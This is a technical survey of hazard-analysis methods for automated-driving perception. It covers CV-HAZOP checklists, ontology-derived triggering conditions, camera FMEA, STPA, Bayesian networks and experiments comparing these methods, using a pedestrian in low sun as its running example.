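In the model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, strikes one or more objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Anything that causes a loss of information along the way counts as a hazard. The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects affecting one another, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. For the medium, these are transparency, spectrum, texture, particles and wave properties such as polarisation.

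The researchers added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower", to the seven standard ones. With 52 parameters and 17 guide words, they had 884 combinations to interpret. Nine experts spent a year on this work, according to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*. At least three people worked through each location, then the group compared and merged the results. Some combinations had no meaning (distance words hardly apply to camera electronics), while others had several. The final list had 947 entries.

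Like the worked row above, one of the original entries combines light source, intensity and "more". Its meaning is "Light source shines stronger than expected", its consequence is "Too much light in scene" and its hazard is "Overexposure of lit objects".

The danger to the pedestrian is slightly different, because the camera reacts to the sun and makes the pedestrian's coat too dark in the image. A separate entry, under the camera's electronics, describes an exposure shorter than expected and the resulting loss of detail. The researchers filed each hazard where it first occurs, so an analyst has to recognize that the hazard in the first entry can cause the one in the second.

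The checklist also has an entry for an object with both shiny and dull surfaces. An engineer who applied it to pedestrians might have thought of black clothes with reflective strips, ten years before Kidd and Spivey found two cars that did not brake for pedestrians dressed this way. But the connection is easier to see in hindsight, since the entry is about glare, does not mention people, and is one of 947.

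### Are the listed hazards really the hard ones?

Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, in which software finds the same point in images from two side-by-side cameras and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task, ruled out 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public datasets, drew outlines around examples of the hazards, and ran six stereo algorithms.

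The researchers divided the error rate (the share of pixels that were wrong) inside the outlines by the error rate in whole images. The 18 ratios, one for each combination of algorithm and dataset, ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, and ten were above 1.6. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. A later analysis in Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023) found the difference statistically significant overall, though not for one of the six algorithms.

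The KITTI results are the least reliable. A laser scanner supplied the true distances, but it covered only 46% of the pixels in whole images and 37% of those inside the outlines. Reflections and very dark materials cause problems for the scanner as well as the cameras, so the calculation probably left out some of the worst pixels.

In 2017, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the exercise with a shorter list and more datasets. Analysts had read the same generic entry in quite different ways, so the researchers rewrote the relevant ones as precise descriptions of what an image must show, and removed duplicates. This left 117 entries. They looked for these in the Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, HCI Training and Freiburg datasets, and ran stereo algorithms on all the frames. (The abstract counts nine algorithms, while the text names eight.)

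They sorted the frames by the share of pixels with a large error. In every dataset and for every algorithm, frames with a listed hazard were more common among frames with at least 20% wrong pixels and less common among frames with under 10%. They published the distributions without a single effect size, so the ratios from 2015 remain the best measure of how much harder the hazards make the task.

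The 2017 result follows partly from the method. The analysts, who knew what troubles stereo software, were instructed to choose the image with the strongest form of each hazard and the largest affected area. The experiments therefore show that experts with a checklist can recognise hard images, but not whether the checklist covers most of what makes images hard. Testing that would require counting the frames on which the algorithms failed although no listed hazard was present. The annotations do not allow this count, because the analysts generally marked only one example of each hazard per dataset.

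The experiments also provide little evidence about trained detectors. None of the six algorithms from 2015 was a trained network, and only one of those named in 2017 was.

### What the datasets lacked, and what became of the list

The analysts found 48 of the 117 hazards in the five groups of datasets combined, and no more than 16 in any one group. Fifty hazards appeared in none of the groups. The analysts set others aside because the affected area was too small, the true distances were missing or the experts disagreed.

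Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing hazards as suggestions for new datasets. Half are border cases, in which the software should still produce something useful, such as dirt in different places on the two lenses, or a light source whose reflection appears at the same height in the image. The other half are negative cases, in which the software should report that it cannot handle the scene, such as a cloud of leaves or pollen hiding the whole scene, dried mud on one lens, or a sensor out of focus. Most benchmarks leave out negative cases, but a car needs to recognize them to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain.

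Zendel, Honauer and colleagues then used the checklist to build a driving dataset, *WildDash* (2018). They collected about 1,800 candidate frames from dashcam videos recorded around the world and chose 141 for the benchmark, plus 15 negative cases that included an upside-down street and an aquarium. They rated each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high, and compared a model's scores across these ratings to estimate how much the hazard lowers the score.

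They had to give up much of the checklist's detail to do so. Few hazards appeared in enough images for a separate score, and a single blurred frame does not show whether the camera moved or was out of focus, so the researchers merged the hazards into ten clusters. The "overexposure" cluster combines low sun with every other kind of glare and halo, so a developer who sees a poor score there cannot tell whether the sun or oncoming headlights caused it.

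By 2023, the online checklist had 1,470 entries, and a second version of WildDash had more than 20 times as many test cases as the first, according to Zendel. The group had also trained prototype classifiers to pick out hazardous frames from raw video, which would remove much of the manual searching.

### Tracing a condition through the pipeline

A checklist entry names a condition and its result but leaves out most of the steps between them. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) traces those steps, describing every triggering condition by its source in the environment, the perception stage it affects, and the effect. For the pedestrian in the low sun, the source is natural light at a shallow angle, the stage is the camera's reception of light, and the effect is low contrast.

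An ontology is a structured vocabulary of concepts, their properties and their relationships. The researchers made one for sources and one for perception stages. Sources are things the car must recognise and respond to (a pedestrian, a parked van), things it should ignore (leaves, litter), or conditions that change the whole scene (light, rain, dust). The lidar stages are the pulse's emission, passage through the air, reflection and reception. A camera only receives light. Both sensors then have recognition stages, such as extracting features and classifying the target.

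The sources can be related in four ways: one can hide another, cover or illuminate it, carry it, or resemble it. For example, an analyst who combines "pedestrian" with "carries" gets the case of a person whose umbrella hides their head.

To generate conditions, the analyst makes a table that crosses the properties of one source with the properties of one stage. For each pair, the analyst imagines the worst plausible value of the source property and marks the size of its effect on the stage property. For a loose object on the road, surface material gets three minus signs under "strength of the reflected signal", because a very dark material returns little laser light, but only one under "amount of reflected signal". The analyst then writes out the marked cells as conditions and rates each for likelihood and seriousness on separate four-step scales.

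Xing and colleagues applied this to their own Level 3 road sweeper, which cleans campus roads. Its camera recognises pedestrians and cyclists, its two lidars detect kerbs and other obstacles, and no software fuses the camera and lidar data. The team derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources. They tested 20 of these on a campus road, and 15 caused unintended behaviour.

| Result | Conditions | Examples |
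|---|---|---|
| Near collision, safety driver intervened | 2 | Water drops on the lidar |
| Risky manoeuvre after a wrong classification | 6 | Strong sun behind a pedestrian at nightfall; a squatting pedestrian; leaves over the camera |
| Hesitant braking | 5 | Umbrella hiding a pedestrian's head; water drops on the camera |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 | Billboard with a picture of a person |
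| No unintended behaviour | 5 | Street lamp behind a pedestrian at night; carton made of a low-reflective material |

The test with the sun behind the pedestrian closely resembles the running example. The camera failed to recognise the person, but the lidar detected a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper steered around it when it should have stopped and waited. The sweeper could hit the pedestrian if they then took a step.

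The sweeper coped with the carton, even though the table gives dark material the strongest possible effect on the lidar signal. It drives slowly and may have come close enough to get a usable echo. Xing and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee that every condition it generates is valid. Fifteen out of 20 is a high yield, but the team selected those 20 as typical, so the share may differ for the other 67.

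The method works best where optics determines the outcome. The researchers consider it impractical to analyse the recognition algorithm theoretically, so they assume that recognition depends on visible features such as colour, texture and shape. That assumption was enough to predict trouble with the umbrella, because it hides the head, but it would not reveal problems with clothing that is merely rare in the training data.

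The method also does not identify the dangerous vehicle behaviour that a condition might lead to. The team identified that behaviour with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. They had already found 16 hazardous events this way, and they combined two of them with the 20 conditions.

### What a component-by-component analysis finds

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) presents an FMEA of a vehicle's forward camera. Ceccarelli and Secci divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and identified 26 failure modes after checking their list against the literature. Many are ordinary faults, such as dead pixels, a cracked lens or a processor that stops responding. The list also includes rain, dirt, ice and condensation on the lens, as well as flare,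 the row of coloured spots that appears when sunlight reflects inside the lens. Flare can occur when no part is broken, so under ISO 21448 it would count as a functional insufficiency with the sun as its triggering condition. A careful FMEA can therefore find some of the hazards that critics of the method expect it to miss.

Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank the failure modes by risk, as a team normally would, because there were no data from which to assign credible ratings. Instead, they simulated the failures in KITTI images, using 130 configurations, and ran six car detectors on the altered images.

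Flare cut one detector's average precision from 89% to 57%. Five hundred dead pixels, a textbook fault, lowered the score by at most four points. Dirt usually made little difference, but the most damaging raindrop pattern cut one detector's score from 88% to 21%. Some true faults had an even larger effect, and one detector's score fell below 1% when the processor stopped correcting the coloured fringes that a lens produces. The researchers drew the flare at random positions with an image-editing library, so these figures need the same caution as those for simulated sunlight in the corruption benchmarks.

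The list has these gaps because it is organized by component. Wrong brightness appears only as a breakdown of the shutter, diaphragm or iris. Fog, dark clothing and a squatting pedestrian are missing because none of them is part of a camera. The FMEA covers the camera but leaves out three other parts of the CV-HAZOP model: light sources, the medium and objects. A team could add "the air in front of the car" and "the pedestrian" as components, but it would then be using most of the HAZOP model.

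### Complete relative to what?

CV-HAZOP describes hazard coverage as a measure of completeness, under which a dataset containing 70% of the relevant entries tests 70% of the relevant hazards. The figure depends heavily on the list of hazards. In 2015, the experts found 76 of 289 relevant hazards in KITTI, or 26%. In 2017, they found 14 of 117, or 12%, although they had added a newer KITTI dataset. Stricter wording and merged entries in the list had halved the coverage of much the same images.

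A list also misses hazards that its underlying model leaves out. The CV-HAZOP model assumes a camera, so an analyst who wants to cover lidar has to add the outgoing pulse. The model does include the algorithm, and one entry there gives incomplete models as a cause of misdetections. For a trained detector, that entry covers every kind of person and object missing from the training data but doesn't identify any of them.

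Combinations of conditions are a bigger difficulty. The running example involves three: the sun, the dark coat and the shadowed house front. The sweeper's 87 conditions form 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three. At ten minutes a test, the pairs would take about 16 working weeks and the groups of three more than eight working years. Some combinations are impossible, such as evening sun and a street lamp at night, but the conditions in the rest can also vary in degree.

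The 2017 guidelines instead recommend images that contain a single hazard. This makes a failure easier to explain, but a dataset built this way would leave out the pedestrian in the low sun. The ontology's relationships do generate some combinations. In one test, traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, and the sweeper made a risky manoeuvre. When the pedestrian also wore clothes similar in colour to the barrels, which ought to be harder, the sweeper only braked hesitantly. Adding up the effects of single hazards on paper would not have predicted this, although chance may have played a part.

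The researchers do not claim to have listed every hazard. Zendel and colleagues call their list "not considered final" and planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use. In their 2017 work, they accept that one test case per hazard is too few and recommend a series of increasingly difficult cases to find the point where the system fails. Zendel states that test data can never fully match the open world. The argument for using a list anyway is that it shows gaps in the test data, since each entry without a matching image is a rough specification for a new test. Zendel and colleagues describe the benefit as choosing the right 100 kilometres to drive instead of driving a million.

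That is a good argument for finding weaknesses early, but neither 100 chosen kilometres nor chosen track tests can show how often a car will fail.

Cause chains can help an engineer decide which combinations of conditions to test first. Low sun, a dirty windscreen and a dark coat all reduce the contrast that reaches the same camera, which is a physical reason to test them together before pairing low sun with, for example, leaves on the lidar. But if the car relies on the lidar whenever the sun blinds the camera, low sun and leaves on the lidar may be the more dangerous combination, and the engineer would discover this only by analysing the whole vehicle.

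## Worked analyses with control structures and Bayesian networks

Guide words help an analyst list conditions such as low sun, and cause chains trace each condition to a wrong object list. Neither method covers what the car does next or how often each condition causes a miss. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers the car's behaviour by working back from possible harm through the commands that control the car. Bayesian networks cover the frequencies by linking conditions and misses with probabilities.

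### From harm to unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, and that a broken part is only one way to lose control. A guide by VTT, a Finnish research organisation, divides the method into four steps.

The analyst first lists losses and hazards. For the car in the low sun, the main loss is a person's death or injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard here is that the car is moving towards a person and is too close to stop. Another is that the car slows so sharply that the traffic behind hits it. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. For the first hazard, the constraint is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path.

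Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and components in the system. The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses speed and path, commands the brakes. The brakes slow the car, and the cameras, lidar and perception pipeline send feedback to the planner. The planner bases its commands on a process model, an internal description of the street, which in this car consists mostly of the object list. A Level 2 car has a second controller, the driver, who can also brake but is also looking into the sun.

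The third step is to find unsafe control actions. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, the analyst considers whether a hazard could arise if a command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. Analysts usually group these cases into four types, which the table applies to the command "brake".

| Type | Unsafe control action | How low sun could lead to it |
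|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not brake although a pedestrian is in the car's path | The camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The planner brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind | The detector reports a patch of glare as an obstacle |
| Wrong time or order | The planner brakes when the pedestrian is only 20 metres ahead | The pedestrian's score passes the threshold only at short range |
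| Wrong duration | The planner releases the brakes with the pedestrian still in the path | The detector loses the pedestrian halfway through the stop |

A test that checks only when braking begins can easily miss the case in the last row. Suppose the pedestrian enters the object list at 40 metres, and the car responds and brakes as assumed earlier. After one second of braking, the detector loses the pedestrian and the planner releases the brakes. The car is travelling at 28 km/h with 22 metres left, and it needs 9 metres to stop. The detector therefore has about 1.7 seconds to find the pedestrian again.

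### Why the planner did not brake

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The analyst traces "braking not provided" back through the pipeline as follows.

1. The planner held its speed because its process model contained no pedestrian. On an empty road, holding speed is the correct response.
2. The process model contained no pedestrian because there was none in the object list.
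3. A filter had removed the pedestrian's box, which scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5.
4. The score was low because the coat's outline was faint, and the training data contained few images like this one.
5. The outline was faint because haze covered it and the exposure control had shortened the exposure for the sun, as its designers intended.

Every element did what its developers specified, so an analyst looking for failed components would find none at any of the five stages.

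The control structure also shows where feedback is missing. The planner receives the same empty list whether the camera has a clear view of an empty street or is blinded by the sun. One remedy is to add more low-sun training data. Another is to estimate the pipeline's current detection range, much as Lee's method does for lidar in fog, and report it to the planner. If low sun cut this range to 12 metres, the car would have to drive no faster than about 34 km/h. Reporting the range would also help in fog or with a dirty lens, whereas low-sun training images would not.

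A loose camera cable could cause the same unsafe control action, and the analyst would record it under the same heading. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore describe STPA as a method for both functional safety and SOTIF. *Missing no Interaction* reports an STPA of automated driving that yielded requirements that included some for hazardous interactions without a malfunction.

### Applications to learned perception

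Early automotive studies analysed the vehicle as a whole. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated car. The main command in its control structure was the trajectory that the driving software passes to the motion control. One resulting constraint was that the software must always provide a valid trajectory while driving on a highway. A trajectory through an undetected pedestrian would violate the purpose of this constraint, but the constraint does not help a perception engineer decide what the detector must achieve.

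Acar-Celik, Cârlan and colleagues (2022), in *Application of STPA for the Elicitation of Safety Requirements*, took the analysis down to a learned perception component. Their requirements address triggering conditions that expose the performance limits of trained models, according to the review by Patel and colleagues, and link each SOTIF requirement to a property of the component, such as its performance. Applied to the running example, the approach might turn "the planner must brake for a pedestrian in its path" into "the detector must report a pedestrian in dark clothing at 25 metres or more with the sun 3 degrees above the road". Engineers can test that requirement, and if the detector fails the test, they can trace the failure back to the hazard. (The wording and numbers are illustrative.)

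Zimmermann (2022), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, analysed openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, and found it difficult to describe its neural network's behaviour in loss scenarios. An analyst can write that the network did not recognise the pedestrian, but cannot explain why.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with trained models and identifies two gaps. The control structures in those papers did not cover the data-driven development of the model, where many of its weaknesses originate, and did not break the model down into the functions of its layers. The paper proposes DeepSTPA, which adds both, and compares it with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system.

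The first addition fits the low-sun case well. The team that assembles the training data is a controller, and one of its control actions is to add images. An unsafe control action is "the team does not add low-sun images of people in dark clothing". The team's feedback is the overall test result, which may hardly change even if the detector often misses people in low sun. The team would therefore see little reason to collect more images.

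The second addition is harder to apply. Engineers design a planner's functions, so they can tell when one deviates from its purpose. An analyst can say loosely that a neural network's early layers detect edges and its later layers detect whole objects, but has no specification for either.

### STPA for end-to-end driving models

A monolithic end-to-end model is a driving system that consists of a single network, with no object list. A modular end-to-end model has separate perception, prediction and planning modules with explicit interfaces, but developers train them jointly.

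In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted STPA to modular driving models. They object that ordinary STPA treats the whole model as one controller and covers only its operation on the road. UniSTPA analyses the model's individual modules and looks for unsafe control actions in five stages: information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment.

Kou and colleagues analyse a Level 3 motorway function that uses cameras, lidar and other sensors. They list four losses, including traffic violations and loss of user trust, and six hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance. They also give 14 representative unsafe control actions, three of which closely concern perception.

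| Stage | Unsafe control action | Suggested causes or remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The planned scenes cover too little variation in light and omit high-contrast tunnel entrances and exits | None published for this action |
| Data preparation | The system does not resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed | Causes include favouring the wrong sensor; one remedy is to estimate each sensor's reliability continuously |
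| Training | The perception module is poor at detecting small objects on the road | Causes include too few examples and poor labels; remedies include a dedicated dataset |

A careful team would have identified low sun as a hazard from the first row, because low sun strains a camera's dynamic range in the same way as a tunnel exit. The row also shows who can act on the problem before anyone has trained a model, namely the people who choose the scenes.

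Kou and colleagues argue that an STPA confined to operation would have missed most of these 14 actions, and 11 of them do arise before deployment. But the researchers did not run an ordinary STPA on the same function, and the fourth step of an ordinary STPA could identify many of the same problems as causes. An analyst who asks why the car hit debris may well arrive at "too little debris in the training data". UniSTPA makes this more likely because it has the analyst examine the stages before deployment. Some of its entries also stretch the definition of a control action, since "insufficient detection of small obstacles" describes a weakness of the model rather than a command.

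The published requirements contain no numbers. For example, the requirement to "construct a dedicated dataset" does not specify how many objects the dataset needs or what miss rate is acceptable after training.

For a monolithic model, the analysis of the development stages would still apply, but the analysis of modules would not. An analyst could still write "the model does not brake for a pedestrian in low sun" and trace it to missing training data. However, the analyst could not follow the middle of the five-stage chain from the brake command to the camera's exposure, because there would be no bounding box or score to examine. Engineers would instead have to change the light in the input images and observe whether the car brakes.

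Kou and colleagues also propose monitors for the car's motion, the quality of perception and the planned trajectory. If a monitor detects a problem, the system can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to other functions or switch itself off. A perception monitor would supply the feedback missing from the low-sun example, as long as it can recognise glare more reliably than the detector can find people in it.

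### From a miss back to its likely cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from "glare" to "miss" means that the chance of a miss depends on whether glare is present, and the table for "miss" gives that chance with and without glare. Engineers can use the network to predict misses from conditions or to infer conditions from a miss.

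Suppose glare is present in 2% of encounters with pedestrians, and the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in glare and 1% otherwise. (The figures are invented.) The forward calculation gives the overall miss rate:

P(miss) = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.006 + 0.0098 = 0.0158

The backward calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

P(glare | miss) = P(glare) × P(miss | glare) / P(miss) = 0.006 / 0.0158 ≈ 0.38

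Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, 200 happen in glare, and the detector misses 60 of those. It also misses 98 of the 9,800 without glare. Glare is therefore present in 60 of the 158 misses, or 38%.

Given a miss, the probability of glare rises from 2% to 38%, so glare is a good place to look first. But most misses happen without it. If engineers made the detector as good in glare as it is elsewhere, the misses would fall from 158 to 100, and further work on glare would gain little.

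Real networks have more variables. Low sun and a dirty windscreen could both have arrows to "glare", and a second arrow from low sun to "lidar misses" would represent the dependence between the sensors. Each added arrow enlarges the table for the variable it points to. If "miss" depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, its table needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each.

### A lidar network built from road recordings

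In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, done with the supplier Bosch, Adee (2023) built a Bayesian network for a lidar system. The test car had four lidars at the corners of its roof and a neural network that detected other cars. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers chose the variables and the arrows between them. In the Bayesian network, a miss depended on whether another object hid the car, whether the car was partly outside the field of view (truncation), and whether the road caused reflections. Reflections depended on the light and on whether the road was wet, and both depended on the weather.

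The probabilities came from labelled recordings, mostly of European motorways. Each table entry is the number of cars missed under a combination of conditions divided by the number of cars recorded under it. Adee divided the area around the test car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and learned separate tables for each cell, because a miss close to the car usually matters more than a distant one.

Misses were rarer at close range and much more common for largely hidden cars. They were only slightly more common in rain than in sunshine, and Adee attributes the small difference to the rain in the recordings being light. Reflections made little difference. There were too few truncated cars to draw a conclusion about them.

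Some cells had empty or erratic values because they had too little data. The thesis gives the total as roughly 20,000 labelled objects, but its counts by road type add up to about 200,000. The grid has 140 cells, and the table for misses divides each into 16 combinations of conditions. Each combination therefore has an average of about 90 cars if the larger total is right, or nine if the smaller one is, and rare conditions have far fewer.

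Adee then searched for conditions that the experts had overlooked, using a method introduced in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021). The method learns the tables from 80% of the data and uses them to calculate the probability of each car's outcome in the remaining 20%. The probability is low if, for example, the detector missed a fully visible car on a road without reflections. The method flags a scene if more than 5% of its cars had outcomes as improbable as the rarest 5% in the training data. Experts then look at the flagged scenes and suggest explanations.

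The experts examined 62 scenes with unusual patterns of misses. They attributed 29 to chance and found a possible new condition in 33. They suggested traffic density and vehicle size most often, 20 times each. Other suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer, roadworks and mistakes in the labels.

To test several changes, Adee altered the network and recounted the flagged scenes. A lower count means the changed network explains the data better.

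| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how often cars are hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Whether a car is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
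| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The increases are reassuring because they show that adding a variable does not automatically improve the result. The test of road type was weak, since only 863 objects came from urban roads. Adee did not test vehicle size, although it came up as often as traffic density.

The discovery of traffic density changed another result. Dense traffic hides cars and also affects misses in other ways, so a plain comparison of hidden and visible cars mixes the two effects. Adee separated them by calculating the miss rate for hidden cars at each traffic density and then averaging over how common each density is overall:

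P(miss | do(hidden)) = Σ P(miss | hidden, density) × P(density)

The "do" stands for an imagined intervention that hides cars regardless of the traffic. In one cell about 60 metres from the test car, the miss rate for largely hidden cars was 0.79 in the plain calculation and 0.95 in the adjusted one. Adee warns that if the acceptance limit were 0.8, a team using the plain figure could accept an unsafe system.

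That warning is debatable. The plain figure is the share of hidden cars that the lidar missed in that cell, and it better predicts how often misses will happen for a fleet in similar traffic. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging how much a remedy against occlusion would help, or for predicting misses in different traffic.

Adee acknowledges that the method can find a new condition only if that condition has left traces in the recordings. These data could not have revealed a problem with pedestrians in low sun, for example, because the labels covered only cars. Adee also notes that the results can look more accurate than they are when the training and test data come from the same places and times.

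### A fault tree turned into a network

*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, starts from a fault tree whose top event is a failure to detect objects correctly. The events below it are triggering conditions (weather and occlusion), functional insufficiencies (such as unfamiliar object types and limits of the sensor fusion) and failure modes (such as missed objects, false detections and sensor errors). Camera and lidar errors must occur together to cause the top event, while any other event is enough on its own.

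Dai converted each gate into a probability table. An OR gate became a table that gives a failure probability of 1 if any cause is present. The network also let Dai make changes that an ordinary fault tree does not allow, giving weather four states, from sunny to foggy, and adding arrows so that weather and occlusion affect the chance of a missed object.

The starting probabilities came from running the PointPillars detector on KITTI, from the literature and from expert judgement. Dai then set the top event to "failure" and used the network to update the other probabilities.

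| Event | Before | Given a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% |
| Limits of the fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% |
| Missed object | 12.81% | 17.30% |
| False detection | 6.07% | 7.91% |

Dai concludes that occlusion and weather are the most significant contributors, and recommends more bad weather in training data and tests. The advice is sensible, but the figures support it only weakly. Occlusion and weather alone add up to more than 100%, because both can be present at once, so the figures can't be read as shares of the blame. Both also rank high largely because they were already common. Relative to their starting values, occlusion rose by 19% and weather by 21%, while the fusion limits rose by 33%.

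The starting values themselves are hard to accept. If either adverse weather or occlusion is enough to cause a failure, as the fault tree assumes, and the two occur independently, then detection fails in at least this share of cases:

1 − (1 − 0.3778) × (1 − 0.4950) ≈ 0.69

No developer would put such a detector on the road. The estimate is too pessimistic, probably because the tree treats the presence of a condition as a failure, although detectors find many partly hidden objects and work in most rain. A separate analysis in the thesis, with a collision as the top event, attributes a rate of 46.06 FIT (failures per billion hours) to perception. That is one failure in about 22 million hours, which seems equally unrealistic, but too optimistic.

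KITTI contains no bad weather, so the weather figures must depend on the literature or on expert judgement. PointPillars uses only lidar, so its results provide no evidence about camera errors or fusion. Dai limits the operational design domain to clear daytime weather, which would exclude fog. Dai acknowledges that expert estimates make the model subjective and recommends refining the tables with data from real driving.

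### What the analyst has to supply

STPA does not produce frequencies. A pedestrian in low sun and a pedestrian carrying a large mirror can both appear as loss scenarios, but the four steps do not show that one is far more common. VTT's guide treats ranking the results as an extension to the method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which limits how many scenarios a team can work through.

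The result also depends on how much detail the analyst includes in the control structure. If perception is a single box, the search may end at "the detector missed the pedestrian". An analyst who draws the camera's exposure control as a separate controller will find that its command "shorten the exposure" is unsafe when a dark-clothed person appears near the sun in the image. That leads to a specific remedy, such as setting the exposure for the road instead of the whole image. Both analyses follow the same four steps, but only an analyst who knows how cameras work is likely to draw the second diagram.

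A Bayesian network gives frequencies, but their accuracy depends on the probabilities in its tables. In the glare example, if engineers know only that the miss rate in glare is between 10% and 50%, the probability that glare was present at a miss lies between 17% and 51%. Reporting 38% without this range gives a false impression of precision.

A missing variable is more dangerous because no calculation within the network reveals it. Suppose that in glare the detector misses 55% of people in dark coats and 5% of people in pale coats, and that the two kinds of coat are equally common in the data. A network with no variable for clothing gives a miss rate of 30% for everybody in glare, which is the correct average for that data. In winter, when nine out of ten people might wear dark coats, the true miss rate in glare would be 50%, but the network would still give 30%.

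STPA and Bayesian networks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An engineer can use STPA's loss scenarios to help choose the network's variables and arrows, then use measured miss rates to decide which scenarios to prioritize. Kou and colleagues cite two studies that combine the methods, one on risks to connected vehicles and one on drivers taking over from a Level 3 system. For the car in the low sun, an engineer would take "glare", "dark clothing" and "lidar also misses" from the loss scenarios, and would then have to measure the miss rate for every combination.

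## Experiments that compare hazard analysis methods

Supporters of STPA argue that it finds hazards that FMEA and FTA miss. Testing this requires applying several methods to the same system, which few researchers have done. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports that many early comparisons involved STPA's own developers and favoured it. In one, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official analysis documents.

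### Students, train doors and anti-lock brakes

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FTA, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Only five had a background in safety analysis. The researchers divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. None of these systems used learned perception.

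For each task, a group had two hours of training and two hours to produce a joint list of software safety requirements. The experiment yielded nine lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used three measures. The first two make up what they call effectiveness.

- Recall is the number of requirements a method produced, divided by the total number that all three methods produced.
- Coverage is the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those about a missing input or a wrong output.
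- Efficiency is the time a group needed, in minutes.

| Method | Average recall | Average coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

The paper describes STPA as 12% more effective than FMEA and 21% more effective than FTA, but these figures are percentage-point differences in average recall. In relative terms, STPA's average recall was about 36% higher than FMEA's and almost twice FTA's.

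STPA also took 28 minutes longer than FTA on average, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner rate it as less efficient. Their rating counts only time, not how much each group found. Dividing recall by time puts STPA slightly ahead of FMEA, at 0.38 percentage points per minute against 0.35, with FTA at 0.26.

Recall normally means the share of everything there is to find. Here, the three methods' averages add up to exactly 100%. If the researchers had merged duplicates, any overlap between the methods would have pushed the sum higher, so a requirement that all three methods found seems to have counted three times in the total. Counted that way, each method would score only 33% even if every method found every requirement. STPA's 44% means that its users wrote the most entries, but it doesn't measure how many requirements they missed.

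Coverage depends less on the length of a list, and STPA's coverage was only about seven points higher than FMEA's. Part of the classification of types came from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, so the classification may have favored STPA.

The differences in recall are statistically significant, but each pairing of method and system produced only one list, so one unusually good session could have shifted the averages. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. Experienced engineers might get different results, especially with a method they have used for years.

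### Emergency braking

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system closer to learned perception, a forward collision avoidance system with a radar and a camera. It warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. A doctoral student with about five years of research experience had applied STPA in an earlier study. A consultant with more than 20 years in industry then applied FMEA without seeing the STPA results. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the analyst or from the method.

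STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21, and the two analyses took about the same time. The researchers matched 13 of the FMEA entries to hazards on the STPA list, and the other eight appeared only in the FMEA. The paper reports that nine hazards appeared only in the STPA, but its matching table shows 11, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.

| Found only by STPA | Found only by FMEA |
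|---|---|
| Wrong input from object detection | Errors in the radar and camera |
| Missing, wrong or false collision assessment | Failure to switch between automatic and manual braking |
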